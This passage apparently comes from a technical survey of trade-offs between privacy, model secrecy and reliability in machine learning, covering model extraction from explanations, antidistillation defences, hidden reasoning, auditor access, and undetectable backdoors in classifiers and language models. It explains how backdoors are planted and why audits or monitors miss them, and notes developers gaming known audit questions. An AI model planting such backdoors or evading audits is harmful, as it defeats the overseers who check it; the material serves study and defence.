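In the two-input model with weights 2 and −2, the explanation for the first input is 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for "yes". A patient with a probability of 80 per cent gets the answer "yes" and explanation values of 0.32 and −0.32. For a patient at 99 per cent, the values shrink to about 0.02 and −0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can work out p exactly. Even without them, he can see that the probability for this patient is unusually high compared with similar patients, which is the evidence required for membership inference.

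Other explanations reveal more about the training data. If the hospital used Papernot's method and showed a doctor the most similar training examples, she would see other patients' records. The hospital could instead tell her only how many of the nearest cases had the same disease. That would reveal less, but the poisoning attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier shows that even a vote can reveal whether someone's record is in the data.

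Shokri, Strobel and Zick examined these risks in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021). Torp and colleagues cite that paper among recent evidence that more interpretable models protect privacy less. The hospital can reduce the risk by giving detailed explanations only to its own doctors, who may already have access to the records, and shorter ones to outside customers.

### Which privacy conflicts with which reliability?

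Torp and colleagues' inversion attack could not reconstruct a recognisable face from the network they trained on shuffled names. Yet the network matched 99.6 per cent of its training photographs to their shuffled names, and only about 0.1 per cent of new photographs to the right ones. An attacker who had a photograph and the name attached to it could run the photograph through the network, guess "member" if the output matched the name, and almost never be wrong. A defence that passes an inversion test may therefore give no protection against membership inference.

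Making a model robust to small alterations in its inputs makes membership inference easier mainly when that robustness doesn't carry over to new records. More training data, a penalty on fitting the training data closely, and differential privacy can all reduce the leak, but they usually lower accuracy or require more computation. This is the conflict that matters to the hospital, so if it uses adversarial training, it should run a strong membership inference attack on the finished model. An audit done before adversarial training could understate the risk.

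Resistance to inversion may be harder to reconcile with robustness, because the conflict comes from the features the model has learned to use. If a face recogniser depends on visible features of a face, an attacker can reconstruct them from the model, and training on more photographs won't prevent this. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can avoid the trade-off. For now, the owner's best protection is probably to keep the parameters secret and return as little information as possible with each answer.

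Training the model to use patterns that people can't see would be a poor alternative for most owners. It makes the model easy to fool, and makes its mistakes harder to predict even when nobody is trying to fool it. A security guard can guess that a face recogniser might confuse two sisters, but nobody can guess which strangers it might confuse because they share an invisible pattern.

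## Does keeping a model secret make it harder to predict?

A clinic can use a diagnosis more safely if it also knows how confident the hospital's model is and which test results would have changed the answer. The same information helps someone trying to copy the model. If the hospital returns only the diagnosis, it slows copying but gives the clinic less information for deciding which diagnoses to double-check.

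Competition is one reason to keep a model secret. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) notes two others: people may find it easier to game a model they can inspect, and a model can leak its training data. The paper also notes that secrecy itself creates much of the demand for explanations.

### Explanations that give the model away

If a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, so an owner who returns the gradient as an explanation reveals all the weights at once.

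Logistic regression takes one more step, because its gradient is each weight multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Suppose a two-input model has weights 2 and −2 and bias −1. A copier who sends (0, 0) gets a probability of 0.2689 and the gradient (0.393, −0.393) as the explanation. Dividing the gradient by 0.2689 × 0.7311 gives the weights, 2 and −2, and the log-odds of 0.2689 give the bias, −1. The copier needs one query instead of three. Milli and colleagues count one query instead of 784 for a model with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a standard image of a handwritten digit.

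Explanations also speed up the search for kinks in a ReLU network. Without them, a copier must measure the slope on each side of a kink by changing one input at a time, which takes about d queries for d inputs. An explanation that includes the gradient gives the whole slope in one query. Milli and colleagues proved that, for a network with one hidden layer of h units, the number of queries needed then grows only as h log h, regardless of d. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights.

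For other networks, they trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. With gradients, a copy of a small network for recognising handwritten digits reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries instead of 1,000. When the same design was trained on CIFAR-10, copying it took 100 queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only by a factor of ten. They helped very little when the copy was a ResNet-18 and the original a VGG11. All these networks are tiny by the standards of 2026, so it is unclear how much gradients would help someone copy a large language model.

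The researchers tried smoothing the explanations with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy versions of the input. The copier did about as well with these as with raw gradients.

A counterfactual explanation shows a person what would have changed the outcome. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) gives the example of a 33-year-old woman whom a model classifies as earning $50,000 a year or less. The model would have placed her in the higher income group if she had held a doctorate, had a capital gain of $33,703 and worked 39 hours a week instead of 40.

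Such an explanation gives the copier a point on the other side of the model's boundary, though it contains no weights. Suppose the two-input model returns only "yes" or "no". It returns "no" for (0, 0), and the nearest "yes" lies just past (0.25, −0.25). The boundary passes through (0.25, −0.25) at a right angle to the line from (0, 0), so the copier can draw the whole boundary from one explanation. He needed about twenty queries when he had only labels. Real explanation tools only approximate the nearest point, so he would need somewhat more than one explanation.

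Aïvodji and colleagues trained copies on their queries and the counterfactuals, so each query came with a nearby example of the other class. They report that the copies were faithful and accurate with few queries on census, criminal-justice and credit records. *DualCF* (2022) presents a later attack of the same kind.

An owner can't always refuse to explain a model's decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues read the EU's data-protection law as requiring explanations of automated decisions that significantly affect people. If a model is simple enough to copy from a handful of explanations, an owner with this duty should probably assume that competitors can copy it.

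### Altering answers to spoil the copy

The owner can also keep giving detailed answers but make them bad for training a copy. In prediction poisoning, a defence for classifiers, the owner changes the probabilities, within a set limit, in the way that most misdirects that training. The hospital's model might calculate 80, 15 and 5 per cent for three diseases and return 45, 40 and 15. The top diagnosis stays the same, so the model's measured accuracy doesn't fall. But a doctor who would have started treatment at 80 per cent may order more tests at 45. The copier can also ignore the probabilities and train on the diagnosis alone.

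Antidistillation sampling applies a related idea to language models that show their reasoning. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use a smaller model, the proxy, as a stand-in for whatever model the copier is training:

1. Compute the gradient g of the proxy's loss on a task the owner wants to protect, such as mathematics.
2. Make a second version of the proxy by moving its parameters a small step ε along g, which makes it slightly worse at the task.
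3. Before the teacher chooses each token, compare the two proxies. If the worse one gives a token a higher probability, training on that token would tend to harm a student.
4. Make the teacher more likely to choose such tokens.

The teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

exp( log p_teacher / τ + λ · [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε )

θ is the proxy's parameters, τ is the temperature, which controls how random the teacher's choices are, and λ is the strength of the defence. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. If the second term is 0 for the more likely token and 0.5 for the less likely one, the less likely token's probability rises to 52 per cent.

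Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. At one setting, the teacher still answered 70 per cent of questions correctly, but students trained on its reasoning were worse at mathematics than they would have been without that training. Raising the temperature alone gave the same protection only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

That is a real improvement, but the defence still gives honest users worse output. In the published examples, which are school arithmetic problems, the teacher's accuracy was 82.0 per cent with a mild version of the defence and 70.8 per cent with a stronger one. Accuracy also understates the loss. With the stronger version, the teacher correctly answered a question about a painter's sales, but its reasoning consisted of stray words such as "fiber" and a claim that the model's main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, a type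 of message between programs.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which correct answers follow degraded reasoning that sometimes switches language. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found loops of repeated tokens, and reports that another defence, DOGe, makes reasoning hard to follow by abruptly changing the topic. Both papers propose replacements that should stay readable. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* targets "thought anchors", the steps that the rest of the reasoning most depends on. A doctor checking the reasoning may well need those same steps.

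The protection may not last either. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. Students of all three teachers at first did worse than a student of the undefended teacher. After further training by reinforcement learning, which a serious copier would probably do anyway, students of the two less degraded teachers had almost caught up. The gap lasted only at the strongest setting, which had made the teacher very bad. The researchers think that even a 10 per cent loss would be too much for a commercial product. They tested only a student of half a billion parameters on mathematics problems, so the result may not hold for larger models or other tasks.

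### Hidden reasoning

Most providers of closed models now hide the full reasoning. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the programming interfaces of GPT, Claude and Gemini return a summary of it with the final answer. Providers do this mainly because they are concerned about distillation, and campaigns such as those TechForge (2026) reported have increased that concern. However, in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models further.

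OpenAI gave other reasons when it hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1, in 2024. It cited user experience and wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of misbehaviour, which works best if nobody trains the model to make that text look acceptable. Summaries can also keep passwords that appear in the reasoning out of the output.

When a company shows only a summary of a model's reasoning, users lose a way to catch mistakes early. A programmer who reads the full reasoning may notice that the model has assumed a folder contains nothing important. If the summary leaves this out, she may find out only after the model has deleted the files. Outside researchers can't check whether the model considered an unauthorised step before taking it, or whether the summary is accurate. Even the full reasoning can omit things that influenced the model, and a summary can leave out more.

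Users probably get little security in return for hidden reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on reasoning reconstructed from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they compared these with small models trained on the full hidden reasoning, which they had obtained through a separate, disclosed attack. After reinforcement learning, the two groups performed similarly on mathematics. Anthropic says it has cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but this doesn't show whether they could do as well with summaries.

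A provider could make its summaries vaguer, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that leaving steps out of a proof hurts a mathematician reading it as much as someone trying to copy the model. However, their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and a summary may be less useful for training a much larger student model.

### What auditors need to see

A model's owner can give auditors more access than customers. For example, the owner of a diagnostic model could show customers only its diagnoses but let a trusted outside auditor examine the model in detail and tell the public what to expect from it.

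*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. They can't try every input, so they have to guess where the failures are, and they can easily miss rare ones such as backdoors. They also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that somebody could remove. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

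Casper and colleagues compare what different kinds of access allow:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Can she copy the parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run test sets, try attacks by hand, try attacks developed on other models | No |
| Queries and probabilities | Also use the probabilities to guide attacks | No |
| "De facto white-box": any computation on the model, through a controlled interface | Also use gradients, study the model's internal units, and fine-tune it to look for dormant abilities | No |
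| Full white-box | The same | Yes |
| Documents and training data | Check how the developer built and tested the model, and trace faults to the data | No |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for audits by query because they show how the system would behave in use, work for any type of model, and carry less risk than stronger access. But it defends query access as a minimum and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Both papers can be right, because queries are enough to show that a model fails on children's records if the auditor thinks to test them, while gradients and internal units can help her find failures she hadn't thought of.

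De facto white-box access lets an auditor run every test in the table that requires the parameters, but not download them. The owner can therefore give auditors this access and still keep the model secret from customers. The interface alone may not keep the parameters secret, though, because Milli and colleagues recovered small models from gradients. For a model like the hospital's, the owner would also need the physical and legal safeguards that Casper and colleagues recommend, such as secure research rooms. A large language model is much harder to reconstruct from gradients.

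In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading closed model that had used more than queries and limited documentation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match this. The benefit to the public will depend on whether these evaluators can run their own computations on the models and publish what they find.

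### Proving which model answered

Even after a thorough audit, the owner could serve customers a model that is cheaper to run than the one auditors tested. A cryptographic proof of inference can guard against this. The owner publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the parameters without revealing them. With each answer, the owner sends a proof that the committed parameters produced it from the customer's input. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", the customer learns nothing else about the parameters from it.

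Proving a run of a large model is still slow. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes, while a graphics chip finishes the run itself in about a second. Newer methods may be faster, but today's leading models are also much larger. An owner could instead prove only a small sample of answers, if auditors choose the sample after customers have received the answers.

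With such a proof, a clinic can verify that its diagnosis came from the model the auditors tested. The diagnosis can still be wrong, and the proof can't reveal a flaw the auditors missed.

### Backdoors in published models

Even if secrecy makes a model harder to predict, publishing its parameters is not enough to make it predictable. The parameters of Llama-2 70B were public when Vafa and colleagues found that people expected it to solve a puzzle that it then failed. Nobody can foresee such an error by reading 70 billion parameters.

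Even an expert with powerful tools may not be able to find a fault that someone hid on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor. It then sells applicants a service that tells them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

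The first construction works in any model and uses a digital signature, the tool that lets software check who issued a file. The company keeps a secret key for making signatures and adds a routine to the model that checks them with a public key. The routine treats part of every application as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's decision. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

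A bank that can only query the model will therefore never notice the backdoor. If the bank has the parameters, it might find the routine, because the construction doesn't hide it, but it still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

Another construction survives full inspection, but only in a much narrower class of models. Random Fourier Features is a method that trains a network with one hidden layer of cosine units. It draws the weights g₁, …, gₘ leading into the units at random and trains only the weights w₁, …, wₘ leading out of them. The decision is the sign of

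w₁ · cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + … + wₘ · cos(2π(gₘ · x + bₘ))

The company draws the g's from a rigged distribution. It knows a secret list of numbers k such that adding k to any input x shifts each g · x by almost exactly ½ plus a whole number. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, which reverses the decision. Even with all the weights and the training data, the bank could not tell the rigged weights from honestly random ones unless it could also solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

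| Construction | Models it works in | Undetectable by queries? | Undetectable with the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Rigged random weights, cosine units | One hidden layer, trained with Random Fourier Features | Yes | Yes |
| Rigged random weights, ReLU units | One hidden layer with random weights | Yes | Yes |

With the cosine backdoor, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use k on any other input. The signature check doesn't have this weakness.

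Practical networks have many layers, and developers train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights would survive that training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to any training method, including methods for language models, if the developer obfuscates the model after training. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can understand how it works. Buyers can avoid this attack by refusing obfuscated models, and the form of obfuscation it requires is far too slow for practical use today.

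Publishing a model helps more against backdoors that come from poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

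The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger from examples, so it doesn't help a defender who has no examples of the trigger or doesn't know there is a backdoor. It also doesn't apply to the rigged weights of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the company plants that backdoor through the randomness of training, without changing the labels.

The bank could ask for a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure, but the rigged weights would pass unless the proof also covered the random numbers used in training. The bank could supply those numbers itself, but this helps only if it also knows which procedure to ask for. It could also try to disable the backdoor with randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the model's inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this works if the input change that triggers the backdoor is much smaller than the noise. If the company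 knows how much noise the bank will add, it can design the backdoor to need a larger change.

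## Do hiding the data and protecting the model conflict?

An owner who can't stop a competitor from copying a model may still want to prove that the copy came from the original. The usual proofs depend on something the model retained from its training data. DP-SGD limits what a model can retain about any one record, so a hospital that uses it to protect patients' privacy may find it harder to prove that someone copied its model.

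### How to recognise a copy

**Backdoor watermarks.** Here the owner poisons its own model. The hospital could take 100 inputs that no clinic would ever send, give each a random diagnosis, and train the model on them along with its real records. It also deposits a timestamped commitment to the model and the inputs, to show later that it didn't invent them after the fact. To check a suspect model, it sends the 100 inputs and counts how many of the random diagnoses come back. An unrelated model can match them only by luck. With n inputs and m possible labels, the probability of at least r lucky matches is the sum, for i from r to n, of

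C(n, i) · (1/m)^i · (1 − 1/m)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. With 100 inputs and ten labels, luck gives about ten matches, and the chance of 30 or more is about 2 in 100 million.

Asokan warns that this kind of watermark can't resist model extraction. A copier trains a surrogate on the answers to ordinary inputs, so the surrogate may never learn the answers to the hospital's odd inputs. The owner can instead give wrong answers to a few customer queries, which a surrogate would learn, but some of those wrong answers may go to honest clinics.

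A dishonest owner can also frame a competitor by registering adversarial examples as watermarks. These examples fool most models in the same way, so the competitor's independent model gives the registered answers too. A judge could prevent this by creating the watermarks himself or checking how the owner made them, but Asokan expects the first to cause a bottleneck and the second to be expensive.

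**Radioactive data.** This method marks the dataset instead of the model. The owner changes some of the training images by amounts too small to see, pushing them in a few chosen directions within the network's internal representation. A model trained on the marked images finds them easier than the unmarked originals. The owner therefore computes

average loss on the originals − average loss on the marked versions

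and a clearly positive result suggests that the suspect model trained on the marked data. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, explain how this differs from a model watermark. If somebody steals the dataset and trains a new model from scratch, the data watermark should expose him, while a model watermark would treat his model as independent.

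**Dataset inference** needs no change to the data or the training. The records a model trained on usually lie further than unseen records from the boundary where its answer changes. The owner measures these distances for its training records and for unseen records, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The owner then sends some of the training records to the suspect model and tests whether their distances in that model also look like those of training records. For the hospital, this would mean sending patients' records to a competitor's server, unless a neutral party ran the test.

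All three methods need a trace of particular records to survive training. Differential privacy doesn't strictly rule this out, because its limit on how much a group of records can influence the model weakens as the group grows. For 100 watermark inputs and an epsilon of 3, the group's epsilon is 300, which sets no useful limit. Experiments are needed to show whether the trace survives clipping and noise.

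### What happened when researchers combined the defences

In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained over 1,000 models on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They combined each ownership method with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 3, and then with adversarial training. The watermark used 100 inputs, and the radioactive marks covered 10 per cent of the training images.

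They called a pair of defences conflicting if combining them lowered ordinary or robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, or watermark accuracy by more than 30, compared with using one defence alone. They also counted it as a conflict if the loss difference for radioactive data was below 0.01 or the p-value for dataset inference was above 0.001.

| Measure | Defences used | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
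|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark inputs matched | Watermark alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| | With DP-SGD | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| | With adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Radioactive loss difference | Radioactive data alone | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| | With DP-SGD | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| | With adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Robust accuracy | Adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
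| | With watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| | With radioactive data | 95% | 69% | 81% |

Dataset inference gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ in every combination. Three of the six pairs conflict by the researchers' thresholds: watermarks with DP-SGD, watermarks with adversarial training, and radioactive data with adversarial training.

DP-SGD damaged the watermark far more than the radioactive data. Each watermark input has its own random label, so the model has to memorise it separately, which clipping and noise make harder. The radioactive images all push the model in a few shared directions, so their effects add up even when each one is small. Adversarial training instead weakens the radioactive marks, because it teaches the model to ignore small alterations like these. The watermark survives, but the model becomes easier to fool, perhaps because the randomly labelled inputs are closer to ordinary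 images in the network's internal representation than they look.

Watermarks and DP-SGD conflict less than the thresholds suggest. On MNIST, the model still matched 36 of the 100 inputs, which an unrelated model would do by chance about 3 times in a trillion. The hospital could use such a result to argue that its model was stolen, though a copy built from queries would probably match fewer inputs. On CIFAR-10, the watermark was lost, since the model matched only 12 inputs, about as many as expected by chance. There was little reason to steal that model, because DP-SGD had already cut its accuracy from 92 to 38 per cent. The researchers did not count this loss of accuracy as a conflict, because they compared the combination with DP-SGD alone.

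The robust accuracies also look too high. The small CIFAR-10 network scored 82 per cent against changes of up to 10/255, well above the score of the strongest model in *Auto-ART* against smaller changes. The attack in these experiments was probably weak, so the 17-point loss from the watermark is only a rough estimate.

A more serious problem is that dataset inference can flag an independently trained model as stolen. Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two random halves and trained one model on each. Dataset inference flagged the second model as stolen from the first, with a p-value of 10⁻¹², although the two had no training images in common. The test may therefore be detecting, at least in part, the kind of data a model trained on rather than particular records, which could explain why DP-SGD didn't affect it. Two hospitals with similar patients could then wrongly accuse each other of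 stealing a model.

### Attempts at repair

Szyller and Asokan looked for settings that would let both defences in a conflicting pair work tolerably well, but found no good balance. Training against smaller alterations removed the watermark conflict on Fashion-MNIST, but gave up protection against larger ones. Marking 20 or 35 per cent of the images didn't stop adversarial training from undermining radioactive data. With DP-SGD, watermark accuracy stayed below 50 per cent at all three values of epsilon they tried.

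They then used DP-SGD for the real training images and ordinary training for the watermark inputs. This restored the watermark to 97 per cent on MNIST and 99 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 12 to 67 per cent, which they still counted as a conflict.

The researchers questioned whether a model trained this way is still differentially private. It should be for the hospital's patients if the watermark inputs are public images that don't depend on the patients' records. A training step on these images uses only the images and the current parameters, and the privacy accounting already covers the parameters. Only the watermark inputs lose their protection, and they contain nobody's private data.

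The same separation did little for adversarial training. Robust accuracy with a watermark stayed at 51 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and rose only from 65 to 69 per cent on CIFAR-10. The radioactive loss difference never exceeded 0.004. This makes sense for radioactive data, because a model's output can't be both insensitive to small alterations and changed by them. Watermarks may still be workable, since Duddu and colleagues count one method as compatible with adversarial training. That method, from a 2023 paper by Thakkar and others, builds the watermark from adversarial examples with larger changes than those the model trains against.

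These conflicts matter more when different parties own the data and the model. Suppose the hospital buys images from a supplier who has marked them so that they can be traced. If the hospital then uses adversarial training for good safety reasons, the supplier can no longer trace the images and may never find out that the marks have stopped working.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals can train one model without pooling their records. A central server averages the updates they compute and sends the changed model back for the next round, so each hospital normally has white-box access to the full parameters. The group can therefore keep the model secret from customers but not from its own members. A watermark could show that a leaked copy came from the group, but not which hospital leaked it if they all held the same model.

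The updates can also reveal patient records. Suppose a hospital uses the two-input model with weights 2 and −2 and bias −1, and computes a gradient from a single patient who has the disease and whose values are (0.6, 0.2). The model gives her a 0.45 probability of disease, and the correct value is 1. For logistic regression, the gradient with respect to the bias is 0.45 − 1 = −0.55, and the gradient with respect to each weight is −0.55 times the matching input, which gives −0.33 and −0.11. The server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient and gets (0.6, 0.2), the patient's exact record. With more patients in the batch, the division gives only a weighted mixture of their records, and an attacker has to do more work to separate them.

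Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number for every parameter. One hospital adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the server sums the updates. The server learns only the total. But every hospital still receives the model, and the total can still leak information about the data, as it did in Shi and colleagues' attack, which used a tampered component. The server also can't check a single hospital's update for poisoning, so this privacy measure makes reliability harder to protect.

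Trusted hardware can protect the model as well as the data. Some processors have a sealed area, often called an enclave, which is designed so that even the machine's operator can't read what is inside. The processor can also prove to outsiders which program is running there. The hospitals could check the program, send encrypted records or updates to an enclave on the server, and then query the finished model without seeing its parameters. But they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. The hospitals would still need differential privacy or a similar limit on what the finished model reveals.

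### Can membership inference prove that a company used someone's data?

A writer who suspects that a company trained a model on her book may want to use a membership inference test as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the test can't supply proof, because nobody knows how often it would give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the book. To find out, she would have to retrain the company's model many times without her book and count the positive results. She doesn't know the rest of the training data, and even if she did, retraining a large model would cost too much.

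Researchers have tried to estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on articles published after the model's training cut-off, but the test may then only distinguish old text from new. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off reduces this problem, but works only for texts from that short period. The developer may also have last collected texts from that source much earlier, in which case none of the tested texts were in the training data.

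Another proposal is to compare the published text with drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text also changes other pages on the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have picked "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on her novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about him.

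They accept three kinds of proof. The simplest is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a text before publishing it. Later she ranks it among all the strings she could have chosen, according to how likely the model finds each. If the model never trained on the canary, and the canary influenced nothing else in the training data, every string was equally likely to be the chosen one. Therefore

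false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and the test accuses the developer if the canary ranks among the top k. With 1,000 strings and a k of 10, the rate is at most 1 per cent, and she doesn't need to know anything about the training procedure. The other two are watermarked text, which works on a similar principle, and getting the model to reproduce a long, unpredictable passage. Cooper and colleagues used such passages as evidence of what DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had trained on, but claimed only that the models had trained on those passages, not on whole books.

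A canary can't help someone who published her work years ago without one. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) try to make dataset inference work for people in her position. They first show how easily the test fails. When they shuffled one blogger's posts at random and trained a model on some of them, the test wrongly indicated that the model had also trained on other posts by the same blogger, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

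To fix this, they generate artificial posts in the blogger's style and use those for comparison. They train one classifier to tell real posts from artificial ones using only the text, and another using the text plus the suspect model's reactions. If the second does better, they attribute the difference to the real posts having been in the training data. They report detecting true cases with high confidence and making few false accusations. This reduces the problem of mismatched comparison texts, but it doesn't seem to answer the Harry Potter objection, because a model that trained on other people's quotations from a post would also react differently to the real post and the artificial one.

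The most direct evidence comes from a model with public training data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The model's developer had already released a version trained on the same data in the same order without these insertions, so the researchers could compare the two models.

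Even with this ideal comparison, the main test identified only 3.8 per cent of new documents inserted once, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A refined version of the test identified 8.8 per cent. Collections were much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting training on the collection, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If the accuser had only the model published before this training stage, she would need 87 pairs.

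The choice of comparison texts mattered even more. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had not put in the training data with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. The model had trained on other scientific papers, which made all such papers look more like training data. Adding more documents doesn't correct this error. Their results therefore support accusations about whole collections when the comparison is fair, but a person accusing the developer of a closed model can seldom show that it is.

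Similar texts also make it harder to tell whether a model was trained on a single record. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often label close neighbours of a training record as members, and *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about near-copies. A developer who trained on copyrighted texts without permission may also escape detection. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, had language models paraphrase texts before other models trained on them. The paraphrases kept the meaning, but the tests they tried became less accurate.

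### Who can still check a private model?

Differential privacy makes it harder to prove that a model used someone's data, because it limits how well any test can detect a single record, including one run by the person who owns the data. Suppose a writer hides a canary in one essay and a developer trains a model on that essay with an epsilon of 2, the value used for VaultGemma. If her test has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it can detect the canary at most 7.4 per cent of the time. This limit rises quickly if she puts the same canary in several essays that the developer treats as separate records.

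A publisher with thousands of articles therefore keeps some ability to check whether a model was trained on them, while a patient with one record loses nearly all of it. A patient who fears exposure wants this, but it leaves her with little evidence if a company trained on her record without permission. She would have to rely on documents, such as the company's list of its training data. According to Ertan and colleagues, the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without technical analysis of the model.

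## Can one deployed model meet all three goals?

A hospital that wants privacy, secrecy and reliability has to apply several defences to one model, and any two may interfere with each other. Testing every pair takes a lot of work, because even 11 defences make 55 pairs. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that predict which defences will conflict.

### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

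In *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) conjecture that a defence against one attack changes a model's exposure to others because it changes how much the model overfits or memorises. They measure overfitting as the gap between the model's accuracy on training records and its accuracy on new ones. They measure how much a model memorises a record by how far the probability of predicting the right label for it falls when the record is left out of training. If leaving out the record of a patient with a rare disease lowers that probability from 90 to 20 per cent, her record scores 0.7.

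The researchers list eight factors that influence overfitting or memorisation. For each one they collected evidence on how it varies with a defence's effectiveness and with an attack's success. If an effective defence and a successful attack both go with more of a factor, or both with less, the defence should make the attack easier. Applied to adversarial training and membership inference, the method gives this:

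| Factor | With effective adversarial training | With easier membership inference | Suggested effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Larger | Smaller | Less |
| Share of rare classes (the "tail" of the data) | Smaller | Larger | Less |
| Number of input attributes | No link listed | No link listed | None |
| Preference for stable patterns, which still hold when the data change | Stronger | Weaker | Less |
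| Smoothness of the loss | Smoother | No link listed | None |
| Difference between outputs on training records and on others | Larger | Larger | More |
| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | Larger | Smaller | Less |
| Number of parameters | Larger | Larger | More |

Four of the six shared factors suggest that adversarial training should reduce leakage, but it increased leakage in experiments by Song and colleagues. The framework gives the right answer only because an expert may decide which factor dominates. For membership inference, the researchers choose the difference in outputs, which the attack exploits directly. That choice is sensible, but with this much room for judgement, it is easier to explain a known result than to predict a new one.

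They did make two new predictions and tested both on census records. The first was that group fairness, which trains a model to treat groups such as men and women alike, would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output. With ten attributes per record, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84 to 78 per cent. With 20 or 30 attributes, fairness training made almost no difference to the error, as they had also expected. The result concerns query privacy, though, because the reconstructed records were not training records.

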